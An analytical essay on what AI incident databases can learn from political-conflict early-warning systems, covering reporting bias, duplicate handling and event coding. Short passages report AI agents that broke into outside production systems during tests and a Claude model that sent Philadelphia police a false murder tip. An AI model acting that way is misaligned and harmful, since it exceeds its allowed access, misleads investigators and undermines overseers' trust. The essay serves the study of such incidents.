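# What AI incident monitoring can learn from political conflict early-warning systems

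## What early-warning systems and AI incident monitors do

Conflict early warning means estimating where war, mass killing or government collapse has become more likely, and telling people who can act on it. AI incident monitoring is newer and involves collecting reports of harm involving AI, such as fraud with cloned voices, wrongful arrests after a false face match or driverless car crashes, in public databases. Most of the reports come from the news. The databases began as archives to learn from, but governments also want to know which dangers are growing, and conflict forecasters have worked on that kind of question for decades.

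*Practices, Principles and Promises of Conflict Early Warning Systems* (Sweijs and Teer, 2022), a review funded by the British government, dates the first big push in conflict warning to the 1970s and early 1980s. The genocides in Rwanda and Bosnia led to new funding in the 1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Western governments shifted attention and funds to counter-terrorism, and the Arab uprisings of the early 2010s caught many of them by surprise. The atrocities in Syria, Iraq and Libya then revived their interest in conflict warning.

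### The parts of a warning

Definitions of early warning differ mainly over what should happen afterwards. In 2009, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) described it as a process that alerts decision-makers to a possible outbreak, escalation or return of violent conflict and helps them understand it. *Warning About War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) adds that it should make the recipient better able to prevent or limit the harm. Sweijs and Teer also include preparing for the consequences. None of these definitions mentions probability, which is important for checking a warning. If we include it, an early warning is a statement, made in time to act on, that a specified harm has become more likely in a specified place or period. It needs an event, a probability, a lead time (the interval between the warning and the event) and a recipient who can act.

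The event being forecast needs a definition strict enough for people to agree later whether it happened. Marshall (2008), in *Fragility, Instability, and the Failure of States*, found no consensus on what a failing state is. In early 2008, a definition that required the complete collapse of central authority fitted only Somalia. Britain's aid ministry classed 46 countries as fragile, and the *Peace and Conflict* report series counted 85 as prone to instability.

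A probability makes a warning checkable. Nobody can refute the statement that war "could" break out somewhere. But if a forecaster gives each of fifty countries a 20 percent chance of war, there should be about ten wars, and two or thirty would suggest that the estimates were wrong.

Marshall observes that earlier warnings leave a wider choice of responses. Lead time also affects which data are useful. Sweijs and Teer recommend slow-moving structural indicators for long horizons and indicators that change frequently for short ones.

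In Sweijs and Teer's procedure, an analyst writes a short brief once an indicator crosses a preset threshold, and a credible person delivers it to decision-makers, who then debate whether to act. Forecasters have often stopped well before that point. *Estimating State Instability* (2012), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, credits quantitative methods with helping to give warnings, but not with helping to develop policies or plans.

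Much of what is called early warning lacks one or more of these parts. The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) illustrates this because its builders made separate components for separate jobs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began the project in 2007 to help American analysts and commanders anticipate crises abroad. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, describes the components in *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*. iDATA is an archive of event data, which are records of who did what to whom, when and where, extracted by software from news stories. iTRACE charts recent trends in those records. Only iCAST makes forecasts, covering 167 countries and looking six months ahead for five kinds of event: domestic political crisis, international crisis, ethnic or religious violence, insurgency and rebellion. The place a forecast specifies matters as much as the event.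 *WIRED* criticised ICEWS in 2011 for missing the Arab uprisings, but the forecasting blog Predictive Heuristics points out that the project covered only Asia at the time.

Before issuing a warning based on a rising trend, analysts have to show that the rise is real and that it will continue or lead to something worse. Data that suit one of these tasks can be bad for the other. Schrodt (2012), in *Precedents, Progress and Prospects in Political Event Data*, gives the example of duplicate news stories. News services repeat stories their editors think are important, so duplicates amplify the politically relevant signal and can help a forecast. But they are a serious problem for measuring a trend over many years, because the amount of repetition also changes over that time.

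An alarm about an event already under way has a recipient but gives no lead time on that event. For example, a report that troops have crossed a border comes too late to warn of the invasion, but it can still serve as an early warning of a further step, such as fighting in the next province.

### The conflict systems

The Political Instability Task Force (PITF) began in 1994 as the State Failure Task Force. Vice President Al Gore asked for it, according to *Improving Forecasts of State Failure*, an academic critique of its methods, and the CIA manages and funds it. Its members, mostly academics, look for conditions that precede civil and revolutionary wars, genocides, mass killings of political opponents and disruptive changes of regime. Their country records go back to 1955, and they aim to anticipate serious instability two years ahead. As late as 2008, Marshall, a member, noted that the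 task force had published nothing in a major professional journal. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) then presented the task force's forecasting model to other political scientists, with the data needed to replicate it.

The task force also supplies event data. The public ICEWS records run from 1996 to March 2023. Schrodt (2023) reports in *PLOVER Event Data Ontology* that POLECAT, a PITF dataset, replaced them in April 2023.

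GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, supplies event data and leaves forecasting to its users. Its creator, Kalev Leetaru, wanted to turn the world's news into a form that computers can analyse, and the data are free for anyone to use. The GDELT Project's *The GDELT Story* reports more than a quarter of a billion event records since 1979, from news in over 100 languages, and lists Google among the project's supporters. The list of sources "grows daily", which widens coverage but makes yearly counts harder to compare.

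Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) run the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which forecasts armed conflict up to three years ahead for governments, the United Nations and aid organisations. It started in January 2017 with a European Research Council grant and has published monthly forecasts since June 2018, according to the project's entry at NAISS, Sweden's academic supercomputing organisation. The forecasts use Uppsala's records of armed conflict and data on factors such as economies, climate and political institutions. For 2026, PRIO (2025) forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Palestine and Israel, and 4,300 in Sudan. The forecast for Sudan was lower than the roughly 7,200 deaths already recorded there in 2025, but it had more than doubled within a month, and Håvard Hegre, who leads the project, called it "a clear warning bell".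 Hegre turned the model's forecast into a warning by pointing out the increase to people working on Sudan.

The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) has recorded political violence since 2005 and uses those records to make forecasts with its Conflict Alert System (CAST). The Paris Peace Forum's *CAST* (2023) describes the system as a tool for predicting violence, its escalation and the start of new conflicts. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, it forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in every country and its provinces for each of the next six four-week periods. ACLED issues new predictions every week and publishes the accuracy of the old ones beside them.

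### The AI monitors

The AI Incident Database (AIID) indexes what it calls "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Its founder, the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor, started work on it in late 2018, first with the non-profit Partnership on AI and later through the Responsible AI Collaborative, which now runs it. Anyone may submit a report, and editors decide what to do with it. Much of the work depends on very few people. The AIID credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, while all anonymous contributors combined come second with 156.

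*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported in August that the numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The editors had added 148 of those entries since the beginning of May, but many concerned older events. One, added more than three years after the event, covers the failure of Google's earthquake alerts to warn millions of people in Turkey in February 2023. Such a delay hardly matters in an archive, but it would make an early-warning system useless.

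The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) relies on software for the work that editors do at AIID. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an OECD expert group develops AIM with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. A commercial service, Event Registry, gathers more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. Since November 2024, language models have sorted the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD's *AIM* site listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026, roughly twelve times AIID's latest published number.

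Part of that gap comes from the inclusion of hazards. Under the OECD's definitions, which date from May 2024, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- injury to people or damage to their health;
- disruption of the running of critical infrastructure;
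- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same wording except that the harm has not happened: the event "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

The definition of a hazard has no time limit, and "plausibly" sets no probability, which limits a hazard's use as an early warning or as raw material for one. Much of what AIM records as hazards also consists of other people's warnings. On 1 December 2026 its entries included a statement by Denmark's central bank about AI and cyber risk, British regulators' advice that banks prepare for AI-driven attacks on cryptography, a stress test by the credit-rating firm Fitch, and a former OpenAI researcher's speculation about a worldwide collapse in asset prices. Another hazard was a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX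 to put a data centre in orbit. If the hazard count doubled next year, the dangers might have grown, or more institutions might have started issuing statements about them. The OECD seems aware of this, since it labels AIM a "media discourse monitor".

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository includes controversies about a system, even without harm. AIAAIC calls itself an independent, open, public interest initiative. According to an undated description in *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, a post on the research blog beSpacific, the repository has more than 1,000 entries.

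The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify AIID's reports by cause, type of risk and severity. It collects no incidents itself, so its size depends on AIID's, and agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. MIT advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative, because AIID depends on voluntary reports. None of the four monitors offers forecasts, so they have counterparts to ICEWS's iDATA and iTRACE but not to its iCAST.

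### Why compare AI incidents with wars

AIID took aviation as its model. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that aviation and nuclear power systematically collected their failures and learned from them, while AI companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. Aviation is probably still the better guide for learning why a particular system failed, but it helps less with predicting what will go wrong next. It also depends on pilots and airlines reporting their own failures, which they do because they trust the system to use the reports for prevention. AI lacks this kind of reporting. McGregor concedes that after eight years, companies and governments have not shared AI incidents in the same way as he had hoped, partly because a company that documents harm creates evidence for the people suing it.

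That leaves the AI monitors largely dependent on the news, as most conflict event data are. Both fields therefore have to ask how much of a change in the record comes from the world and how much from the people recording it. Atherton gives the example of a cluster of mid-2026 AIID entries from Kosovo. Election deepfakes there had led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards, so the cluster does not measure how often such harm occurs in Kosovo compared with elsewhere.

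Both fields also deal with deliberate harm. The MIT tracker tags about half of AIID's incidents as deliberate, and fraudsters, like armed groups, adapt. Sweijs and Teer warn that malicious actors may read the findings of conflict warning systems and react to them, which is one reason they prefer closed systems to public ones. This is rarely a concern in aviation safety. In both fields, the gravest harms are rare and unlike one another, and the data is meant partly for governments. AIM's stated purpose is to help policymakers, among others, and to show risk patterns over time. Conflict researchers have already tried to meet such expectations, and others have scored their forecasts against what happened.

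The comparison between the two is weakest in what they observe. Conflict forecasters start from a nearly fixed list of countries, with decades of records for each, including the quiet years. They need the quiet years to train a model to distinguish what precedes war from what precedes peace. AI incident monitors have no such list. Developers replace their systems within months, the same model runs inside thousands of products, and incident databases include only cases in which something went wrong or might have.

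AI harms also seem less likely than political crises to share warning signs. Marshall's survey found that models built to predict civil war, genocide or regime collapse used much the same indicators, and Marshall concluded that "early warning of what" might matter less than it first appears when choosing them. Weak states are prone to many kinds of trouble at once. McGregor, by contrast, sees profoundly different causes behind AI incidents such as a camera that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, a chatbot allegedly involved in a teenager's suicide, and face-swapping used to get past a bank's identity checks. If so, a single index of "AI risk" would have far fewer common indicators to draw on than an index of state weakness, and each kind of harm would need its own warnings.

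In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article published in the Oman Observer in August 2026, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called for an "AI early-warning mechanism". A series of incidents that summer prompted the proposal. In one, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI took several days to realise the agents were its own. Under the proposal, AI companies and intelligence officials would meet weekly to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, and would send a classified assessment to one senior White House official with authority to order tests or convene an emergency response.

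The proposal clearly specifies who would receive a warning, which conflict early-warning systems have often neglected. It is vaguer about what event the warning would describe and how probable that event is, since the council would ask for the "most dangerous plausible story" behind the signals. Much of its evidence would come from inside the companies and so would be unavailable to a database built on news reports.

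Several steps separate a harm from an official's decision, and any of them can fail on its own. An event is recorded only if someone reports it and an editor or a program recognises it as an incident. Analysts can identify a trend in the records once they have allowed for changes in news coverage and in how much people use AI. Forecasters can then estimate what comes next, but they have to test these estimates against later events before anyone relies on them. Someone must then turn the forecast into a warning, and an official must decide to respond.

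## Which events get reported and recorded

Databases built from news reports miss much of the political violence and AI harm that occurs. Forecasters could work with them if the share missed were constant across years and places, because recorded events would still rise and fall with actual harm. Conflict researchers have tested whether that share is constant, mostly in places where someone other than journalists also kept records.

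### Six gates

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and a public database. (McGregor, who founded AIID, is a co-author.) An event has to pass all of them:

- detection: the harm happens and someone can notice it;
- attribution: someone recognises it as a failure of an AI system;
- recording: someone makes a record of it, and the record survives;
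- disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it;
- capture: the database's editors or software pick up the report;
- scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

In an invented example, an automated system wrongly stops the benefits of 1,000 people in a year. Half of them realise that the decision was a mistake (500). Of those, 40 percent find out that software made it (200), and 80 percent of those still have the letters to prove it (160). A quarter take their letters to a journalist or lawyer who makes the case public (40). The database's contributors come across half of the public cases (20), and its editors accept 90 percent of these (18).

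The recorded count is the number of harms multiplied by the six pass rates: 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 18. The product of the six rates, here 1.8 percent, is the reporting probability, which is the chance that an event ends up in the database.

Suppose a newspaper opens a hotline for people who have lost their benefits, and the share who go public doubles from a quarter to a half. The next year's count would rise from 18 to 36, although the system had harmed as many people as before. Even if the agency had fixed enough errors to cut the number of victims to 700, the count would have risen to 25. In practice it would probably rise further, because the newspaper's stories would lead other people to recheck their own letters, and more cases would pass the detection and attribution stages.

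Multiplying the probabilities also exaggerates the differences between kinds of harm. A dramatic accident with an 80 percent chance of passing each of six gates has a 26 percent chance of reaching the database. A quieter harm with a 40 percent chance at each gate has a 0.4 percent chance. The accident is 64 times as likely to be recorded, though it is only twice as likely to pass any one gate.

### Comparing the news with military records

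To measure how likely news outlets are to report an event, researchers need a list of events that does not depend on the news. American and coalition forces in Afghanistan kept an internal log of incidents, and WikiLeaks published more than 70,000 entries from it. Soldiers may have had reasons to misdescribe civilian deaths, but they were not writing for the public and had little to gain from falsifying the time and place of an attack.

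In an early comparison, O'Loughlin and colleagues found that ACLED's news-based records matched this log well, both month by month for the whole country and province by province over two years. Weidmann (2013), in *The higher the better?*, tested whether the match held for smaller units. Weidmann kept only deadly clashes between insurgents and government or coalition forces in 2008 and 2009, which left 2,568 events in ACLED and 3,559 in the military log. For each place and period, Weidmann noted whether each list had at least one such clash, then calculated the correlation between the two lists, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none.

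| Place and period | Number of cases | Correlation between ACLED and the military log |
|---|---|---|
| Province, one month | 816 | 0.68 |
| District, one week | 41,392 | 0.29 |
| Square of about 20 km, three days | 546,507 | 0.15 |

ACLED matched the military's records well at the coarsest level, by province and month. The military logged a deadly clash in 503 province-months, and ACLED recorded one in 429 of those. By district and week, however, more than half of the violent cases in each list were missing from the other.

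Some of those events had made the news but were recorded in the wrong place. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Weidmann describes matching 1,077 pairs of events from the military log and Uppsala's news-based records. Only about half of the news locations were within 15 kilometres of the true position, and the errors were larger farther from densely populated areas. Casualty figures agreed in about half of the pairs, with no sign that the media systematically inflated them. Weidmann argues that poor locations should not affect the comparison by district, because news reports usually name the district. But an error of 15 kilometres would still put some events in the wrong district, so the mismatch probably includes both missing and misplaced events.

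A news-based dataset may therefore be good enough for warning a government about a province next month, but not for warning a town about next week. AI incident databases could have a similar limitation. The total for AI-assisted fraud might follow the real level reasonably well, while the few entries about one bank or one chatbot would be weak evidence of the level there.

Gaps in the data do the most damage when their cause is also a factor the forecaster is studying. Mobile phones, for example, might help insurgents organise, but they also help witnesses call reporters. Weidmann (2015), in *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, took military records of almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan and checked which had appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with mobile coverage were more likely to appear. When Weidmann used only the attacks in the news, mobile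 coverage seemed to increase violence, but the effect disappeared with the full military records.

Most countries have no leaked log, so Weidmann also proposed a test that needs only news-based data. Journalists will hear about an attack that kills twenty people whether or not the area has a phone signal. If phones affect only whether attacks get reported, their apparent effect on violence should shrink as death tolls rise. It did in the data that Pierskalla and Hollenbach had used to argue that phones increase violence in Africa.

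That result is open to dispute. *A re-assessment of reporting bias in event-based violence data* (2017) repeated the test with several variations and found no sign of reporting bias in versions that changed how events were ranked by death toll. Phones might also actually cause more small attacks without affecting large ones, which would produce the same fading pattern. The Afghan finding is stronger because it uses a separate record of the attacks.

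People could easily misread AI incident counts in a similar way. Chatbot users can post their transcripts online, whereas someone refused a loan by a credit-scoring model has no comparable record to show. A database could therefore contain more chatbot incidents even if chatbots did not cause more harm.

### What journalists leave out

Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*, interviewed journalists about how they choose which violence to report. Several said that violence is much more likely to be reported if people die, and more likely if the victims are American or Western. Governments also influence what gets reported. Shaver and colleagues give the example of internet blackouts, which probably kept information from reporters after protests in Iran in 2022. Earlier research that they review found that the media report a smaller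 share of political violence before elections than after, which is a problem for anyone trying to warn of election violence.

One interviewee said that attacks on the security forces in Burkina Faso no longer make international headlines, even when six or ten people die, because they happen so regularly. This may be the most troubling example for early warning, because if attacks become less likely to be reported as violence becomes routine, the recorded count can level off while the violence is still getting worse.

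Most datasets draw on written articles, so they also miss events that journalists covered only in photos or video. Over one month in 2023, Shaver and colleagues identified 65 protests and similar events that the Associated Press planned to cover. For 25 of them, the agency planned photos or video but no article.

Processing more text by computer does not necessarily produce better event data. In *Using machine-coded event data for the micro-level study of political violence*, Hammond and Weidmann (2014) compared GDELT with two hand-coded conflict datasets. They described the overall correlation as "mediocre" and found major geographic bias at the local level. They advised researchers studying local conflicts to consider waiting for software that could locate events more reliably. Hand-coded datasets also come mostly from the news, so this comparison cannot reveal events missing from all three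 datasets.

### Estimating what every source missed

Without a military log, researchers can still estimate the total number of attacks from two incomplete lists. Suppose one list has 60 attacks, another has 40, and 24 attacks appear in both. The first list contains 24 of the second list's 40 attacks, or 60 percent. If it also contains 60 percent of all attacks, the total is 100. In general, the estimated total is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the overlap, which here is 60 × 40 ÷ 24 = 100. The two lists together contain 76 different attacks, so by this estimate about 24 are missing from both.

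The calculation can fail if the second list is not a fair sample of all attacks. If another 100 attacks took place in a valley with no phone signal and no reporters, neither list would change, and the estimate would still be 100 when the true number was 200. Less extreme gaps in coverage have a similar effect. If both lists favour attacks near cities, they will overlap heavily and look more complete than they are.

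The estimate can also be too high. One list might concentrate on the capital and the other on the countryside, which leaves little overlap even if few attacks are missing from both. Researchers may also miss that two entries describe the same attack. If they recognised only 12 of the 24 matches, they would estimate a total of 200 attacks instead of 100.

Shaver and colleagues point to a more flexible approach, published by Cook and colleagues in 2017. Their statistical model estimates how likely an event was in each place and period and, separately, how likely each source was to miss it. Both probabilities can depend on local conditions such as distance from a city, so the model does not require reporters to have equal access everywhere. It estimates how often each source misses events largely from disagreements between the sources. Cook and colleagues found that the correction substantially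 reduced bias, but it still needs at least one source that sometimes reports from places the others neglect.

Political scientists checked two datasets of attacks on civilians by the FARC, a Colombian rebel group, between 2002 and 2009 against a fuller archive from a Colombian research centre, which drew on local newspapers and victims' testimony. One dataset was Uppsala's, which is coded by hand, and the other was ICEWS, which is coded by machine. The two performed about equally well, which is encouraging for machine coding. But the same features of a municipality, some of them related to remoteness, explained under-reporting in both, so if neither dataset showed attacks in a remote area, that would be poor evidence that the area was peaceful.

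An estimate of this kind based on AIID and AIM could be wrong in either direction. Mengesha and colleagues think that the two probably draw on many of the same sources, and AIM has more duplicate entries. Shared sources would make the estimated total too low, while unmatched duplicates would make it too high. An analyst could not tell from the two lists alone which error was larger.

### Which AI harms get through

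Few AI harms have an independent record comparable to the Afghan log, although California's compulsory reports on driverless-car collisions come close. Mengesha and colleagues therefore rely mostly on judgement when they sort AI harms by their chance of entering a database. They give the best chance to sudden, novel and dramatic harms that clearly involve AI and have vocal, English-speaking victims, such as a fatal crash of an autonomous vehicle. They give a moderate chance to algorithmic bias revealed by a lawsuit. They give the lowest chance to slow, diffuse harms, such as a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone having noticed the pattern.

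Their work on chatbots and self-harm gives some idea of how much goes unrecorded. For 2025, they found six AIID entries about individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three such cases in AIM after removing duplicates and general stories. They estimated that in about 4 million conversations in the United States that year, a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them.

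That estimate is rough. Mengesha and colleagues started from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combined this with OpenAI's figures on how often its models gave undesired answers, and assumed that other companies' chatbots were similar. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the true number would still be thousands of times the number of recorded cases. Much of the gap arises because news outlets cover a death followed by a lawsuit but usually not a bad answer in a private conversation, and neither database is designed to count conversations.

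For harms as private as these, and for harms that have become very common, such as sexual deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. Reporters may lose interest once a harm is routine, as with the attacks in Burkina Faso. The number of recorded voice-cloning frauds, for example, could stop growing while the fraud continues to spread.

AIID's reliance on a few people affects which incidents it records. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. The incidents credited to Atherton equal more than half of AIID's numbered total. Most contributors seem to send in articles they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts or translation software to search the foreign press. If one person has less free time, or starts following another country's newspapers, the record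 can change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

Criminals do not report their own use of AI, and failed attacks tend to go unreported. Companies know about many other incidents, but few laws require them to publish what they know. McGregor's point about lawsuits suggests that a cautious company may avoid recording an incident, or may record it and keep the record private.

Companies also have a security reason to stay silent. Describing how an AI agent got into a server also reveals the weakness to attackers, and the server's owner may not want the publicity. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic gives both reasons for not naming the organisations that its models affected.

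### The false tip in Philadelphia

A company that wants to disclose its incidents may still fail to find some of them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, and that staff found a fourth case in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. That case dated from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other case as serious.

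The October report that withheld the organisations' names covered behaviour that Anthropic considered much less severe, with minimal effects on the outside world. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, it filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings.

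Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip from Anthropic's report. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area at the time, although the page contained no description of a culprit. The model's instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, creating accounts and entering personal data, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

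The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they then found it labeled as spam in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to the department.

Without Anthropic, this case would almost certainly have gone undetected. The police website held a copy of the tip, but it was labelled as spam, so nobody had a reason to look at it. Even if a detective had read it, attribution would probably have failed, because the message resembled a vague recollection from a member of the public. The detective might have dismissed it as useless, or even as a hoax, but would have had little reason to suspect an AI system. Records existed both on the police website and in Anthropic's logs of the test, but only Anthropic could connect the message to its model.

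Once Anthropic had disclosed the case, database editors could easily record it, because the police issued a statement that identified their website and national news outlets covered the story. Without the police statement, editors would have had only Anthropic's account of an unnamed department, which would have been harder to check or match with other reports.

People could still disagree about whether this case counts as an incident. AIID accepts near harms, so a false murder tip seems to qualify. Under the OECD's definitions it looks more like a hazard, because the tip never reached an investigator. If it had got past the spam filter and sent detectives after the wrong person, it would clearly have been an incident, even though the model would have behaved the same way.

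The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". For early warning, such a delay can be almost as bad as missing the case altogether. Other police forces with online tip forms could not learn from the case until October, and an analyst counting incidents over the summer would have missed it.

Voluntary disclosure also makes it hard to compare companies. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published some of what it found, so incident databases may contain more entries about its models than about those of a competitor that did no such search. An analyst who ranked AI developers by recorded incidents could therefore warn about the one that monitors its models most closely.

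## How news reports become event records

Before analysts can count a news story, a person or a program has to turn it into a record. In the largest conflict datasets, and in AIM, software does most of this work. Even with perfect news coverage, the counts would be wrong if the software misread stories or recorded the same event more than once.

### Coding a single sentence

Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), in *Science*, explain machine coding with the sentence "Secretary of State John Kerry complained about Russia's support of Syria's Bashar al-Assad". The software divides the sentence into a subject, a verb and an object, then looks up each part in a dictionary, which in this field means a long list of names or phrases, each with a code.

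The actor dictionary lists Kerry as a member of the US government. Actor codes are made of three-letter blocks. *Automated Coding of Very Large Scale Political Event Data* (Schrodt and Yonamine, 2012) gives the examples ISRMIL for the Israeli military and SIEGOV for the government of Sierra Leone. By the same rules, Kerry is coded as USAGOV and the target of the complaint as RUSGOV.

A second dictionary links verb phrases such as "complained about" to categories of action. The categories come from CAMEO, a standard list of political actions. The *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook* (Schrodt and Yilmaz, 2007) has 20 main categories, from public statements (01) to mass violence (20). Most are subdivided. For example, category 14 is protest, 142 is a hunger strike, and 1421 is a hunger strike for a change of leadership. Kerry's complaint belongs in category 11, "disapprove".

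*CAMEO Scale* (Schrodt 2007) gives each category a score from −10 for the most hostile acts to +10 for the most cooperative. Parus Analytics' *CAMEO Event Data Codebook* describes the scores as roughly equivalent to the Goldstein scale, which political scientists had used with an older list of actions. Criticism scores −2, an arrest −5, a demonstration −6.5 and an abduction −9, while signing a formal agreement scores +8. The finished record contains a date, USAGOV, "disapprove", RUSGOV and −2. An analyst can add up these scores for each week to see whether relations between two governments are getting worse.

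The record omits Assad, although the complaint was about support for him. The score depends only on the category, so a demonstration by fifty people gets the same −6.5 as one by half a million, and both count as more hostile than an arrest.

Researchers accept these losses because the software is so fast. Schrodt and Yonamine estimated that human coders record five to ten events an hour, while their own program, TABARI, processes about 5,000 sentences a second. By their estimate, a project taking in 100,000 stories a day, as the largest did at the time, would need a permanent team of 100 to 400 human coders, even after discarding duplicates and irrelevant stories. Software also lets researchers change a category and recode several decades of news within minutes.

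### Where the dictionaries fail

Dictionary coding works best on plain, literal sentences about the present. When Schrodt and Yonamine collected news about the Middle East, their search for "Jordan" also returned stories about the basketball player Michael Jordan. Those were easy to discard, but reports on international football caused more trouble because they use the names of countries and the vocabulary of war. Schrodt and Yonamine illustrate this with an invented sentence, "Fans eagerly await tonight's battle between the Netherlands and Spain". Programmers can tell the software to skip any story containing a sporting phrase, but this sentence has no obvious one. In places with little other news, sport can make up a third of the stories.

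Software may record a political metaphor as physical violence. *Measurement of event data from text* (2025), a review of coding errors, gives the example of a prime minister who "attacked his opponent in the debate".

Software can also misdate events. Articles commemorating the Second World War can produce records of new hostilities between the United States, Germany and Japan. Older systems used the publication date as the event date, so they could record an article on the anniversary of Pearl Harbor as a present-day attack.

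Planned events cause a similar problem. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Algerian activist's hunger strike. The paper uses PLOVER, a list of actions that the Open Event Data Alliance's *PLOVER* page describes as CAMEO's intended replacement. Under PLOVER, announcing the strike counts as a threat, staging it as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as a concession. Sentences reporting these three actions all contain the same two actors and the words "hunger strike", so a program that matches keywords can easily confuse them.

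Many older systems took an event's location from the line at the top of the article that gives the reporter's city. They could therefore record an attack in a remote province as having happened in the capital.

Duplicate stories are hard to remove. A news agency may publish several versions of a story about a bombing as the death toll rises, and newspapers reprint them with small changes. Schrodt and Yonamine's team at one point treated two stories as duplicates if their first 48 characters matched, which missed duplicates whose opening words had been corrected. Another common method, the "one-a-day" filter, keeps only one record per day of the same action between the same two actors.

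*Event data in forecasting models* (Schrodt 2015) shows how this filter can let false events accumulate as news coverage grows. Suppose software has an 80 percent chance of coding any one story correctly. If only one newspaper covers a car bombing, there is a 20 percent chance of a wrong record. With ten stories, the chance of at least one correct record is 1 − 0.2¹⁰, or almost 100 percent, but the expected number of wrong records is 10 × 0.2 = 2. The filter merges the eight correct records into one. If the two wrong records have different codes, the filter keeps both, and the dataset contains one real event and two false ones. Ten more stories would add about two more wrong records but no second real event.

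Choosing the most common code among the ten stories would solve the problem if the software could identify them as reports of the same bombing. Schrodt therefore suggested grouping stories by incident before coding them, as Google News already did. AIM uses this approach.

### Checking the records against real protests

Wang and colleagues tested how much these errors affect protest data. They compared GDELT and ICEWS, both fully automated, with the Gold Standard Report, a hand-coded dataset that the non-profit MITRE Corporation had compiled from local and international news about Latin America since 2011. If all three datasets recorded the same protests, their counts should have risen and fallen together even if their totals differed.

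The automated datasets GDELT and ICEWS agreed only weakly with the hand-coded dataset, with average correlations across Latin America of 0.222 and 0.229 respectively. They agreed slightly better with each other, at 0.317. Wang and colleagues also used a global dataset from the University of Illinois that combines human and automated coding. It matched GDELT's record of a protest on a given day 17.2 percent of the time and ICEWS's record 10.3 percent of the time.

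The datasets agreed more on weekly or monthly protest counts than on daily ones, probably partly because a protest dated one day late creates a disagreement in daily data but usually not in monthly data. They also agreed more on countries that the Western press covers more, such as Brazil, and during large surges. Both automated datasets captured the rise in protests in Venezuela in early 2014, for example. Detecting a surge that large is less useful for early warning, because by then anyone reading the news could see it. A forecaster would want to detect the smaller changes beforehand, on which the datasets agreed least.

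Wang and colleagues followed GDELT's links to the original articles to find out how many of its protest records described real protests. GDELT had 431,549 protest records from its launch in April 2013 to early July 2014, and 344,481 of them had a valid link. The researchers filtered these by keyword and date and removed duplicates, which left 113,932. A machine-learning classifier classified only 49.5 percent of those as describing actual protests, and a manual check of 1,000 records gave a roughly similar share.

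Wang and colleagues report that only 21 percent of GDELT's valid links pointed to a true protest, though the counts in the article would give about 16 percent. Some of the rest were repeated reports of real protests, which the filters also removed. These repeats inflate a count of protests just as much as reports of protests that never happened.

ICEWS did much better. About 80 percent of its keyword-filtered records were protests, compared with 49.5 percent for GDELT, and fewer than 20 percent were duplicates. Yet ICEWS tracked the hand-coded counts no better than GDELT did. One possible reason is that ICEWS missed some events. Predictive Heuristics' *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison* concluded in 2013 that it did, and that GDELT greatly overstated the number of events.

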